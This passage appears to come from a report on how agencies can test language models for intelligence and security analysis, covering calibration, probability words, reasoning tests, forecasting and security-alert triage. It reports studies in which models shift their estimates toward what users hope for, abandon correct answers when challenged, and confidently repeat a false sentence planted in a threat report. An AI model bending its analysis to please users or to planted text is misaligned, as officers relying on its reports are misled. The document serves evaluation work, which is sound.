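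The instructions in that test told each model that the answers were its own, which may have raised its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense ran a separate experiment for *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). They placed the same answer in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Across six open models, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how they measured confidence. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 8 to 22 points.

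The researchers inserted each of the four options in a multiple-choice question as the answer in turn, including ones the model would never have picked. Only one option could be right, so the model's four confidence figures should have added up to 100%. They totaled between 198% and 315% when the answers seemed to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they seemed to be the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues trace most of the problem to the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. This training made the models more accurate but added 13 points to their average calibration error. The chat format added about three more. To improve calibration, they suggest pasting the model's answer into a new message as if a user had written it, then asking for a confidence figure there. An agency could easily automate this, but the totals above 100% show that much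 overconfidence would remain. If the change lowers every figure by the same amount, it also won't help a reviewer choose which answers to check.

Another remedy is to let the model think for longer. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reasoning models at up to three levels of effort, along with two models that don't reason at length. Each model was asked 400 questions about statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and had to give an estimate and a range that it was 95% sure contained the truth. The ranges contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort. Across the reasoning models as a group, more effort improved neither the estimates nor the reliability of the ranges. GPT-5.2's typical error did fall from 71% to 39% between low and medium effort, but high effort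 hardly reduced it further.

This doesn't contradict the LifeEval result, which compared different models rather than the same model thinking for longer. Choosing a better model seems to help more than having a model think for longer. Web search didn't reliably help either. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, it made two of the more accurate models significantly worse.

The ranges can be corrected by widening them. Hobor and colleagues took questions with known answers and divided the error in each estimate by the width of the model's range. From these ratios they worked out how much wider the ranges should have been to contain the truth 95% of the time, then widened the ranges for new questions by the same factor. Most of the corrected ranges came close to the 95% target. The researchers say that the ranges had to be two to five times as wide, although their formula implies four to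 ten. If a model estimates that a brigade has 40 to 50 missile launchers, a range five times as wide runs from 20 to 70. The wider range is more realistic, but it may be too vague to plan with. The correction also requires at least 15 cases with known answers for each model and subject.

### Confidence that ranks but doesn't verify

Mezzi and colleagues found that models reading full threat reports confused the attack a report was about with others mentioned in passing. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested newer models on the same public collection of reports to see whether confidence could help reviewers separate good extractions from bad ones. The two main models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, were both low-cost and were asked to extract the names of hacking groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques. Each model stated its confidence, and Qian also ran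 every extraction five times to see how often each result recurred.

Stated confidence could not be used as a probability. It averaged 80–90% or more, while only 5–32% of the extracted items matched the answer key. The key listed only the main group and vulnerabilities in each attack, so it omitted about a fifth of the extracted items even though they were relevant. Rescoring with fuller labels reduced the calibration error of the agreement figures in five of six groups, but stated confidence was still far too high. A more expensive OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, did no better.

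Qian treats consistency, usefulness for ranking, and calibration as three separate properties. On the larger part of the collection, GLM's stated confidence in group names had a calibration error of 53 points, compared with 26 points for agreement across runs. But stated confidence was slightly better for ranking. The 30% of names with the highest stated confidence were 33 points more accurate than the whole set, compared with 30 points for the names with the most agreement. Stated confidence was far too high nearly everywhere, but it tended to be higher for correct names. A reviewer could therefore use it to decide what to read first, but not as the probability that a name is correct.

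A model can also give the same wrong answer on every run, because a group mentioned only as background is in the text each time. Nearly two thirds of the items Qian analysed were background mentions, while only 1.2% had no support in the text.

To test whether the models' confidence depended on the facts, Qian added one false sentence to each of 45 reports. When the sentence said that the attackers had used a particular vulnerability, the models reported it as part of the attack in 96% and 100% of cases. On average, they were as confident about the invented vulnerabilities as about the real ones. Even when the sentence said that the vulnerability was unrelated to the attack, DeepSeek linked the two in 27% of cases and GLM in 4.5%. Qian didn't run this experiment on the more expensive model, which might have done better. But an adversary who can plant one sentence in a source may get the model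 to state a false claim with high confidence, and asking the question again won't reveal the error.

Confidence can still save reviewers some time. Among the vulnerabilities with the most agreement, 17–19% were correct, against 5–6% overall, so a reviewer who started there would find correct ones about three times as often. With group names, 11 of the 13 ranked highest were wrong, although the names near the top were better than average as a whole. Qian concludes that reviewers may use confidence to choose what to check first but must never use it to decide what is true. These savings come from simulations, and nobody has yet timed real analysts working this way.

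### Answering only above a threshold

An agency can also use confidence to decide which answers to accept at all. The software passes on an answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and people deal with the remaining questions themselves. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 test questions and gets 150 wrong:

| Threshold | Answers passed on | Left to people | Wrong answers passed on | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
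|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 150 | 15% |
| 60% | 900 | 100 | 92 | 10% |
| 80% | 700 | 300 | 42 | 6% |
| 95% | 400 | 600 | 12 | 3% |

With a threshold of 80%, the number of wrong answers falls from 150 to 42, but people have to work through 300 questions, 192 of which the model had already answered correctly. At ten minutes a question, that is 50 hours of work. If the agency can tolerate an error rate of at most 5%, a threshold of 80% is too low. A threshold of 95% leaves more than half the questions to people. The agency might try 85% or 90%, or decide that the model saves too little time to be worth using.

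The gain from a confidence threshold depends on how well the confidence figure ranks the answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* uses a model's agreement with itself as the measure of confidence. Keeping only the answers on which GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time dropped 23% of the questions but lowered the error rate only from 52% to 48%. The same rule helped more with the smaller version of the model when it was told to reason step by step, dropping 41% of the questions and cutting the error rate from 42% to 28%.

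Testers have to set the threshold using cases like those the model will handle in use. Suppose the agency with the 1,000 test questions chooses a threshold of 80%, expecting 6% of the accepted answers to be wrong. Its real questions are harder than the test questions. Because the model's confidence falls less than its accuracy does, 650 of the next 1,000 answers still pass the threshold, and 130 of those, or 20%, are wrong. The agency can't tell from the software's output that the error rate has risen.

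Published results are consistent with this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a confidence score that combined agreement and the model's stated confidence had a calibration error of about 18 points on familiar kinds of question and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced these to about 10 and 18, which narrowed the gap from about 13 points to about 8. When Qian moved to 30 newer threat reports, confidence was still useful for ranking the extractions, but the thresholds had to be reset.

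An agency should therefore choose its threshold on one set of recent cases and measure the error rate on another, since a threshold looks a little better on the cases used to pick it. It should count errors only among the answers that pass the threshold. Finding no errors in 300 accepted answers would support an error rate below 1%, but if only 40% of answers pass, testers need about 750 questions to get that many. They should repeat both steps when the supplier updates the model or the material changes.

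### What "very likely" has to mean

American intelligence reports rarely state a probability to the nearest percentage point. Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
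| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets. It also separates likelihood, which is about an event, from confidence, which is about the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst may think an attack very likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one doubtful source. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. A language model's "90%" is often ambiguous in the same way, since it could be the chance that the attack will happen or the chance that the model has read the report correctly. A prompt should ask for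 the two separately.

The shared scale addresses a long-standing disagreement about what probability words mean. In a CIA survey of 240 analysts and 63 policy officers, people broadly agreed on the meaning of "likely" and "probable" but not "possible", and the policy officers consistently read the expressions as less probable than the analysts did. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that analysts seldom use the scale because it is cumbersome. Even so, *Decision-making Under Uncertainty* (Gourley, 2026) presented the same seven bands as a common language in July.

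Language models use words for probability much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the right order but generally gave them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and later asked what number that word meant. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

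This experiment tested vocabulary, not whether the things that models call "very likely" happen 80–95% of the time. A model may correctly interpret "very likely" as about 90% and still apply the term, or the number itself, to claims that are true 65% of the time. Telling the model to follow Directive 203 changes its wording but doesn't make it better at judging its own accuracy. The directive can't guarantee an analyst's accuracy either, but readers may take a familiar term as a sign that the writer has shown they can use it accurately.

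Testers can check a model's confidence only by collecting its judgements and counting how many prove true. Suppose they gather 200 claims that a model called "very likely", and 132 of them (66%) are right. The true rate is then probably between 59% and 73%, so on this evidence the model's "very likely" means "likely". Twenty claims would be too few. If 16 of them were right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, which covers most of the ranges for both "likely" and "very likely". Forecasts are slow to test because the outcome may take years to emerge, if it ever does, so testers will need past questions whose answers came out after the model's training ended.

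The agency can then have the model state its confidence as a number and have software choose the word based on how often the model has been right at that confidence. If claims the model rates at 90% have been right 66% of the time, the software should print "likely". These words are too coarse for sorting alerts, however, because real threats are so rare that even after a useful flag, the probability of a threat may be below the lowest range that has a word.

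## Testing whether the model reasons soundly

A model can report every fact in a file correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, as the chatbot in the ship case may have done with the manifest. Reasoning therefore needs its own tests. The most famous ones are a poor guide today because they have become too easy for models and never closely resembled intelligence work.

### Old failures of logic

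In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The curse was a weakness of recall, though it looks like a failure of elementary logic, because models could make the reverse connection when the prompt included the fact. An analyst can get around it by supplying the relevant document.

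A year later, researchers at Apple created GSM-Symbolic, a test that rewrites grade-school arithmetic problems. They changed the names and numbers, and sometimes added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Remarks like this cut scores by up to 65%, although the strongest models lost much less. Critics replied that many of the smaller drops, which came from changing only names and numbers, could have been due to chance.

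Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used longer puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Models that reason step by step solved short stacks and failed completely on tall ones. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of finishing is:

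0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36

A model could therefore understand the puzzle and still fail it about two times in three. Critics also pointed out that the written solutions for the tallest stacks were too long for the models to output, that some of the paper's other puzzles had no solution, and that the models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Models have improved a lot since then. When ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, first appeared, the leading models solved almost none of either. The best now solve most of both, so it isn't safe to cite the kiwis or the tall stacks as faults of a current model without repeating the test on that model. The reversal curse may persist for obscure facts.

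The kiwi problem is still worth copying. Testers can add an irrelevant but alarming sentence to a harmless case, such as a note that the suspect once studied chemistry, and see whether the model's verdict changes.

### Why a solved puzzle proves little about a threat

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle whose rules are all stated and reliable, and anyone can check the finished solution. But an analyst who reads that a man has bought two tonnes of fertiliser may not know whether he owns a farm or whether the informant who reported the purchase has a grudge against him. The analyst has to decide how much weight to give each report before reasoning from it.

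Sound reasoning can lead to a false conclusion when the source is wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence relied on an informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of mobile laboratories for biological weapons. An analyst could have reasoned from his account without error and wrongly concluded that Iraq had these laboratories.

Intelligence questions also often lack an agreed answer to grade against, and asking experts for one may not help. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 on a scale where 1 means no effect. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the differences, and the true answer was unknown, so nobody could say which team was right. A tester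 who used one team's answer as the key would have marked good work wrong.

### The same data under three requests

Allen and Peterson avoided this problem by simulating the data, so they knew the correct answer. The data covered prices at 50 hospitals over five years, during which 18 of the hospitals merged. The mergers gradually raised prices by 7–10% in three of six departments and had no effect in the other three, for an average rise of about 4.2% by the end. A competent analysis that lumped all the departments and months together would find about 2%.

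They gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all of which could run code. One request was to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. Another said the user wanted to show that they do, and a third said the user wanted to show that they don't. Each model answered each request 30 times, or 15 times for Google's models, which cost more to run.

The data and the underlying question never changed, so the estimates shouldn't have changed either. But Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user hoped for no effect. The models that were most accurate under the neutral request were often the ones that moved most. Allen and Peterson measured the movement for each department as:

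compliance = (neutral estimate − pressured estimate) / neutral estimate

If a model estimates a 4% rise when asked neutrally and a 1% rise when the user wants no rise, its compliance is 0.75. A compliance of zero means the user's preference didn't change the model's estimate.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, usually appears as agreement with an opinion the user has stated. Here the users stated only a goal, and the models still changed their analysis. Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable analyst knows more defensible ways to handle the data and so has more ways to reach a welcome answer. A capable model may also be better at inferring what the user wants.

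One fair objection is that "I want to show" can be read as a request for advocacy, like a client's instructions to a lawyer, so a model that obliges is arguably doing its job. Allen and Peterson answer that a helpful model could present the case kindly without changing the estimate. Their answer seems right for a tool that supports security decisions, because an officer who reads the estimate later may never see the request that produced it.

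The compliance measure also has limits. A model that always gave the same wrong estimate would score perfectly, so steadiness is not a reason to trust a weak model. The measure covers only pressure towards finding no effect. The models tested are no longer the newest, and the link between accuracy and compliance may have weakened or disappeared in newer ones. The researchers think developers could train models to resist such pressure.

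An agency can run this test cheaply on its own cases. Testers ask about each case neutrally, then ask again saying that the user expects a threat, and again saying that the user expects none. They should also repeat the neutral request, because a model's answers vary a little anyway. If the verdict changes in 6 of 100 cases when testers repeat the same words, and in 25 when they add an expectation, the expectation accounts for roughly 19 of the changes.

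A model swayed by its users' expectations will raise false alarms if it finds threats for suspicious users, and will miss threats if it clears cases for users who hope to clear them. Analysts with a long queue have an obvious reason to want cases cleared. If a model does either, the agency can have software set the wording of each request so that analysts can't add their expectations to it.

### Grading a model by the analysts' own standards

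American analysts already have to resist this kind of pressure. Directive 203, the source of the probability bands, forbids letting policy preferences influence a judgement. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine detailed "tradecraft" standards. ODNI and the agencies it oversees grade finished reports against these standards, so they can grade a report without knowing whether its conclusion is true.

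John Borek, who teaches intelligence analysis at the University of New Hampshire, and Seth Marcotte, a recent graduate of the programme, used ODNI's scale to rate reports from Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot and compared the results with those of human analysts. The university's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) summarises which standards the models had difficulty meeting and which they met best. The table lists those results beside the directive's requirements. A dash marks a standard the summary doesn't cover.

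| Standard | What the report must do | The models |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Describe their quality, age, motives and possible deception | Weak |
| Uncertainty | Give likelihood and confidence, and explain what causes the doubt | Weak |
| Information and assumptions | Keep information, assumptions and judgements apart | Weak |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations | Strong |
| Relevance | Explain what the findings mean for the reader | Strong |
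| Argument | State a clear message, support it and admit contrary information | Strong |
| Change | Say how the judgement differs from earlier ones | – |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement possible | – |
| Visuals | Use charts or maps where they help | – |

The summary gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the gaps were or whether the analysts did better. Still, it is worrying that the models did well on the parts of a report that make it persuasive but badly on the parts that let a reader check it.

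The third standard requires analysts to distinguish information, assumptions and judgments. The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument. Analysts must state an assumption when their argument depends on it, and explain what follows if it is wrong. Suppose the information is a manifest that lists vacuum pumps. An analyst may assume that the buyer is a front company, and then judge that the pumps are for enriching uranium. If the report combines all three in one confident sentence, the reader can't see that the judgment depends on the assumption about the buyer.

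The first standard depends partly on what the model receives. No analyst could say that an informant has a grudge if the file doesn't mention it. Before blaming the model for describing its sources poorly, testers should check that the documents they supplied contain the necessary facts.

The accuracy standard may conflict with how an agency tests a model on facts. The directive tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A model that doesn't know a date of birth should abstain, but a model asked what an adversary is planning should give a judgement, with its likelihood and the reasons for doubt.

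### How far to trust the grades

ODNI's raters grade a report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard except accuracy. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) notes that accuracy gets one of three labels, "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". If an agency adds up the other eight grades, the maximum is 24. A report that earned 0 on its sources and 3 on the other seven standards would get 21, or 88%. Van Gelder discusses a better approach, in which a report has to reach a minimum grade on essential standards however well it does on the rest.

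The grades also depend on who gives them. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, found that single raters applied the standards unreliably, while the combined ratings of three independent raters were reasonably consistent. Van Gelder, who belonged to the same research project, adds that the raters worried about box-ticking. A tired rater may look for signs that a report separates facts from assumptions without checking whether it does so correctly.

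Language models are very good at producing such signs. A model will add a section headed "Alternative explanations" to anything if asked, so the heading alone may account for some of its high marks for alternatives. A useful alternative would change what the reader does, and a good report also describes what evidence would point to it. The low marks for sources and uncertainty are harder to dismiss, since superficial signs would tend to raise them.

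*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that the intelligence profession's standards rest more on the opinions of respected insiders than on experiments, and that some recommended practices may make analysis worse. If so, a model could meet every standard and still judge badly, which makes the standards more useful for catching reports that nobody can check than for proving that a checkable report is right.

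Testers can make the grading less subjective by building known flaws into the evidence. They might write a file of ten documents about an invented smuggling ring. One report comes from a rival smuggler, another is four years old, and nothing in the file shows who owns the warehouse. A sound answer has to mention all three. The testers then have an answer key for the reasoning, even if reasonable analysts would disagree about the conclusion.

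The directive already requires each American intelligence agency to review its finished reports against the standards. An agency could include the model's reports in that review alongside the analysts' reports, without labels showing which are which. Police forces would have to set up a similar review themselves, because the directive doesn't apply to purely law enforcement information.

### An oral examination and a panel of coders

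In February and March 2026, faculty at the US Army War College gave four models the oral examination that its students, who are senior officers, take after their core courses. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) calls the exercise MilBench. Eight volunteer examiners on three panels questioned the models aloud, starting with two or three questions from the students' list and then asking their own follow-ups. They graded the models on integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication.

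No examiner failed any model. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged an A, while ChatGPT 5.2, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 each averaged a B+. One examiner said that some of the models were among the best students of the past five years. The college had not given the models any of its course materials, which makes the results more impressive.

ChatGPT's pass was slightly generous, because students need at least a B in every category and its lowest category grade was a B−, although its combined grades were high enough. All the examiners knew they were grading machines, which may have made them kinder or harsher. Claude's lead was the same with every panel, but the statistical test treats each category grade as a separate observation. An examiner who likes an answer will probably grade it higher in all three categories, so the evidence is weaker than the number of grades suggests.

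The examination measures whether a candidate knows the theories of strategy and can apply them clearly in conversation, so a strong result is good evidence that a model can explain deterrence to a general. It is weak evidence that the model can tell a real warning from a planted one, because the exam doesn't include a file of conflicting reports and nobody lies to the candidate. Boyce and colleagues acknowledge that the exam doesn't measure the judgement an officer needs.

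The follow-up questions revealed more than the grades did. ChatGPT cited an outdated procurement system as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini called one military concept by another's name, and its answers got worse as the session went on. All four models tended to back down when challenged. Claude immediately replied "Of course. You're right" when told that it had made a planning error.

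Giving way is correct when the challenger is right, so counting concessions isn't enough. Testers should challenge a model's right and wrong answers in the same words, without adding any evidence. In an invented example, two models each face 100 challenges to right answers and 100 to wrong ones:

| | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 90 |
| Model B | 10 | 60 |

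When challenged, Model A changes its right answers almost as readily as its wrong ones, so an analyst learns almost nothing by challenging it. A senior officer with a firm opinion could make a model like this withdraw a correct warning with one sentence. Challenging Model B is useful because it mostly keeps its right answers.

Another test compares a model's judgements with those of people who have already studied the same material. Andrew Keith did this in a 2025 thesis on political objectives in past wars. According to Air University's summary, *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, ChatGPT's classifications agreed with a human research team's in 60% of cases and DeepSeek's in 53%. The summary concludes that the models still struggle with the nuanced reasoning that national security requires.

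That may be true, but agreement is hard to interpret without two more figures. One is how often the model would agree with the team by luck. A standard correction is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two equally common categories, chance agreement is 50%, so ChatGPT's 60% agreement gives a poor kappa of 0.2. With ten, chance agreement is 10%, so the same 60% gives a respectable 0.56.

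The other missing figure is how often a second human team would agree with the first. If two teams of historians matched in only 65% of cases, a model that matched in 60% would be close to the best anyone could expect. The 29 research teams produced widely different estimates, so agreement among experts shouldn't be assumed. An agency that tests a model this way should have at least two people classify every case separately before it looks at the model's answers.

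### Reading a change over time

Warnings often come as a change in numbers, such as more fuel deliveries to a base or a sudden end to daily calls between two phones. The University of Virginia used a benchmark called BEDTime to test whether models can describe such patterns. *Testing Time* (2025), the university's first account of this work for intelligence readers, covered 13 models and concluded that AI struggles to reason about time.

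*BEDTime* (Sen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on series of numbers from sources such as share prices and the heart rates of newborn babies. In one task, the model had to say whether a description, such as a steady rise with a dip near the end, was true of the series. In another, it had to pick the right description from four. Some models received the series as text, and others received it as a chart.

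GPT-5.4-mini did best in both formats. The table gives its accuracy on three of the five collections.

| | True or false, text | True or false, chart | One of four, text | One of four, chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 68% | 79% | 61% | 73% |
| Newborn heart rates | 63% | 69% | 96% | 98% |
| Long artificial series | 89% | 97% | 76% | 98% |

Guessing would score 50% on the true-or-false task and 25% on the other. The wrong descriptions were as different from the right ones as the researchers could find, so the questions were easy and 69% is a bad result. In practice, it is better to show the model a chart than text. When people graded free-form descriptions by the older GPT-4o, it identified the main patterns 89% of the time from a chart and 36% from text.

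With the heart rates, the model almost always chose the right description out of four, but was wrong nearly a third of the time when it had to judge one description alone. Perhaps it is easier to see which of four descriptions fits best than to decide whether one fits well enough. Analysts usually face the harder task, because a report gives them one description of events and no alternatives. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions would therefore overestimate how well the model would do at analysts' work.

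Sen and colleagues also tested the models on deliberately damaged data. Text-only models tolerated losing up to a quarter of the values but performed much worse once half were missing. Added noise worsened the performance of every kind of model. Intelligence data has similar gaps and noise, so testers should delete values from their own series until the model fails, and record how much missing data it tolerated.

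The two accounts differ on whether longer reasoning helps. According to the university's summary, models' judgements often become more convoluted and less reliable with more time to reason. Sen and colleagues found that telling text-only models to reason step by step raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, partly because one model refused fewer questions. Sen and colleagues' later figures deserve more weight because they are more specific and easier to check, although they don't cover every kind of reasoning the summary may refer to.

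BEDTime measures much less than the university claims. The university presents it as a measure of reasoning about time, including the order of events and their causes, but Sen and colleagues removed all the dates from the data, and each series tracks only one quantity. A model could get a perfect score without working out that a phone call came before an explosion, or whether the two were connected. A poor score still matters, because a model can't explain a rise it fails to detect. The models tested were mostly small or inexpensive, so an agency with a larger one should run the test on it before drawing conclusions.

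### Forecasts that events can settle

Forecasts can be checked without an answer key, since events eventually show who was right. Some of the evidence from forecasting favours the models. Allen and Peterson cite two studies, each co-written by one of the two, in which models outperformed people at strategic tasks. One was a tournament that tested foresight about new business ventures before the outcomes were known, so no model could have learned the answers in training.

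This is a stronger result than passing an exam, because nobody had to decide whether an answer sounded wise. A model that judges new companies better than people do is worth testing on security questions, but its skill may not carry over to threats. People who plan an attack hide what they are doing and may leave false clues, while founders usually want people to know about their company. There are also far fewer attacks than companies to learn from.

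For such a trial, the usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that forecast is:

(p − o)²

The scores are averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Like accuracy, this score can make a poor forecaster look good when events are rare. Suppose an agency asks about 100 possible attacks and one of them happens. A forecaster who says 1% every time scores 0.0099. A second forecaster, who gives 40% to the attack that happens, 10% to nine that don't, and 0.5% to the other 90, scores 0.0045. Both scores look very good, but only the second forecaster told the agency which attacks were more likely. Testers should therefore compare a model with a forecaster who knows only the base rate, like the first one here. The second forecaster's score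 is 54% lower than the first's.

The analysts should forecast the same events as the model, on the same day and with the same documents, and record their probabilities before they see the model's. The agency can also average the two sets of forecasts and score the average alongside them. If the average scores better than both, the model is adding something that the analysts lack, even if its own forecasts are worse than theirs.

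## Testing whether the model can sort security alerts

Testers can evaluate a model better on security alerts than on strategy questions or forecasts. A large network can raise tens of thousands of alerts a day, and testers can be certain which ones come from an attack if they stage it themselves. They record everything the computers log during the attack, note which entries the attacker caused, and replay the recording to any model. Testers can also count the model's misses and false alarms, because it must either close each alert or escalate it.

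### From detector to decision

Most of the work in triage is looking things up. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou worked as entry-level analysts in a university's security operations centre and built an agent to do the lookups for them. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* traces the agent's work on one real alert.

A detector had flagged a computer because its encrypted traffic with an outside server matched the pattern of a known backdoor, a hidden way into a machine. The agent searched the network logs and confirmed the traffic. It then looked up the server on VirusTotal, which combines results from many antivirus tools. Of 95 tools, 17 flagged the server's domain name, but none flagged its numerical address. The agent found the computer's internal address in other logs, identified the device from the records of assigned addresses, and found its owner in the staff directory.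 It reported that the computer was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain. An analyst reviews such a report before anyone acts on it.

An analyst might have closed the alert if the lookups had shown that the owner was a researcher studying this backdoor, so the decision depends on which records someone thinks to fetch.

Banstola and colleagues triaged eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and found the agent about 40% faster. Some of this difference came from having already seen the tickets on the second attempt. When the agent went first, it took 10.0 minutes on average, and the later attempt by hand took 10.4. On first attempts alone, triage took 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, on four tickets each. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports time savings of 45–61% and 22–29% higher accuracy on simulated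 cases with a commercial tool.

### When the model has to find the evidence

Models do very well when they are given the evidence behind an alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave models each alert with a recording of the network traffic that triggered it. On 100 alerts, half of them real attacks, GPT-5 missed two attacks and raised no false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed none and flagged four harmless alerts as attacks, though on a smaller second set it missed one attack out of five.

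Exam-style tests are further from the work of sorting alerts. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) asked models multiple-choice questions about malware and threat reports, and counted an answer as right only if it included every correct option and no others. The models scored 23–34% on malware and 43–53% on the reports. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a model would dismiss an alert about a real attack.

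In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) made the model find its own evidence. Their test, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of logs from a network under attack into Wazuh, a program that raises alerts when log entries match its rules. The model starts with only one alert. It can search the logs by rule, computer, user, address or time, count how often something happened, and look for unusual patterns. Then it must close the alert or escalate it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 come from the attack.

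The researchers tried five common ways of organising the work, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | What the model does | Attacks missed, of 225 | Miss rate | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Searches up to three times, then decides | 91 | 40.4% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its decision | 115 | 51.1% | 65 |
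| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five | 116 | 51.6% | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 | 54.2% | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, answers its own checking questions, then revises | 158 | 70.2% | 69 |

The simplest method did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and did worst. It was slightly less accurate than a program that closed every alert without reading it, which would have been right 82% of the time.

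Of the 225 attacks, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five methods, so the evidence needed to catch an attack was usually available. An agency that escalated an alert whenever any of the methods did would have missed only 12% of the attacks, but its analysts would have had to review about 27% of all alerts.

### Why the model closed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues found that the model treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. When ReAct investigated attacks, it closed 69 of the 70 alerts for which no search returned a record, and 47 of the 155 for which at least one did. Across the five methods, searches returned no records for 211 of the 602 missed attacks.

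An empty search result is good evidence that an alert is harmless only if the search would probably have found something in a real attack. Attackers often look for hidden pages on a web server with a program that requests thousands of likely page names. In one case from a second set of logs, the model searched for the page named in the alert and found only the alert itself, because the attacker's program had requested that page only once. A search for the attacker's address might have found the other requests.

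Managers could easily overlook this fault, because closing an alert after an empty search is usually right. In the test, it was right 937 times and wrong 211 times. Attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise anyway, so these figures don't prove that empty searches caused the misses. But ReAct's extra misses came mostly from the cases where it found nothing. On the 120 attacks where both methods found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79.

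Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned correct closures into false alarms, whereas Chain-of-Verification withdrew so many escalations that the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had fetched no new record, so it was only reinterpreting evidence it had already seen. A supplier who says that its model double-checks every answer should therefore have to show how many correct answers the check makes wrong.

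The model also gathered no more evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though a wrongly closed alert may never be reviewed again. ReAct averaged 1.24 successful searches before escalating and 0.92 before closing, and three of the other methods showed the same pattern.

A correct verdict doesn't mean the model investigated properly either. For each staged attack, Begimher and colleagues had engineers list the facts that a thorough investigation should uncover beyond those in the alert. Amazon's agent recognised nearly all the attacks but found only 41.9% of these facts. It could correctly identify an intrusion without reporting which files the intruder took.

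### A separate challenger and judge

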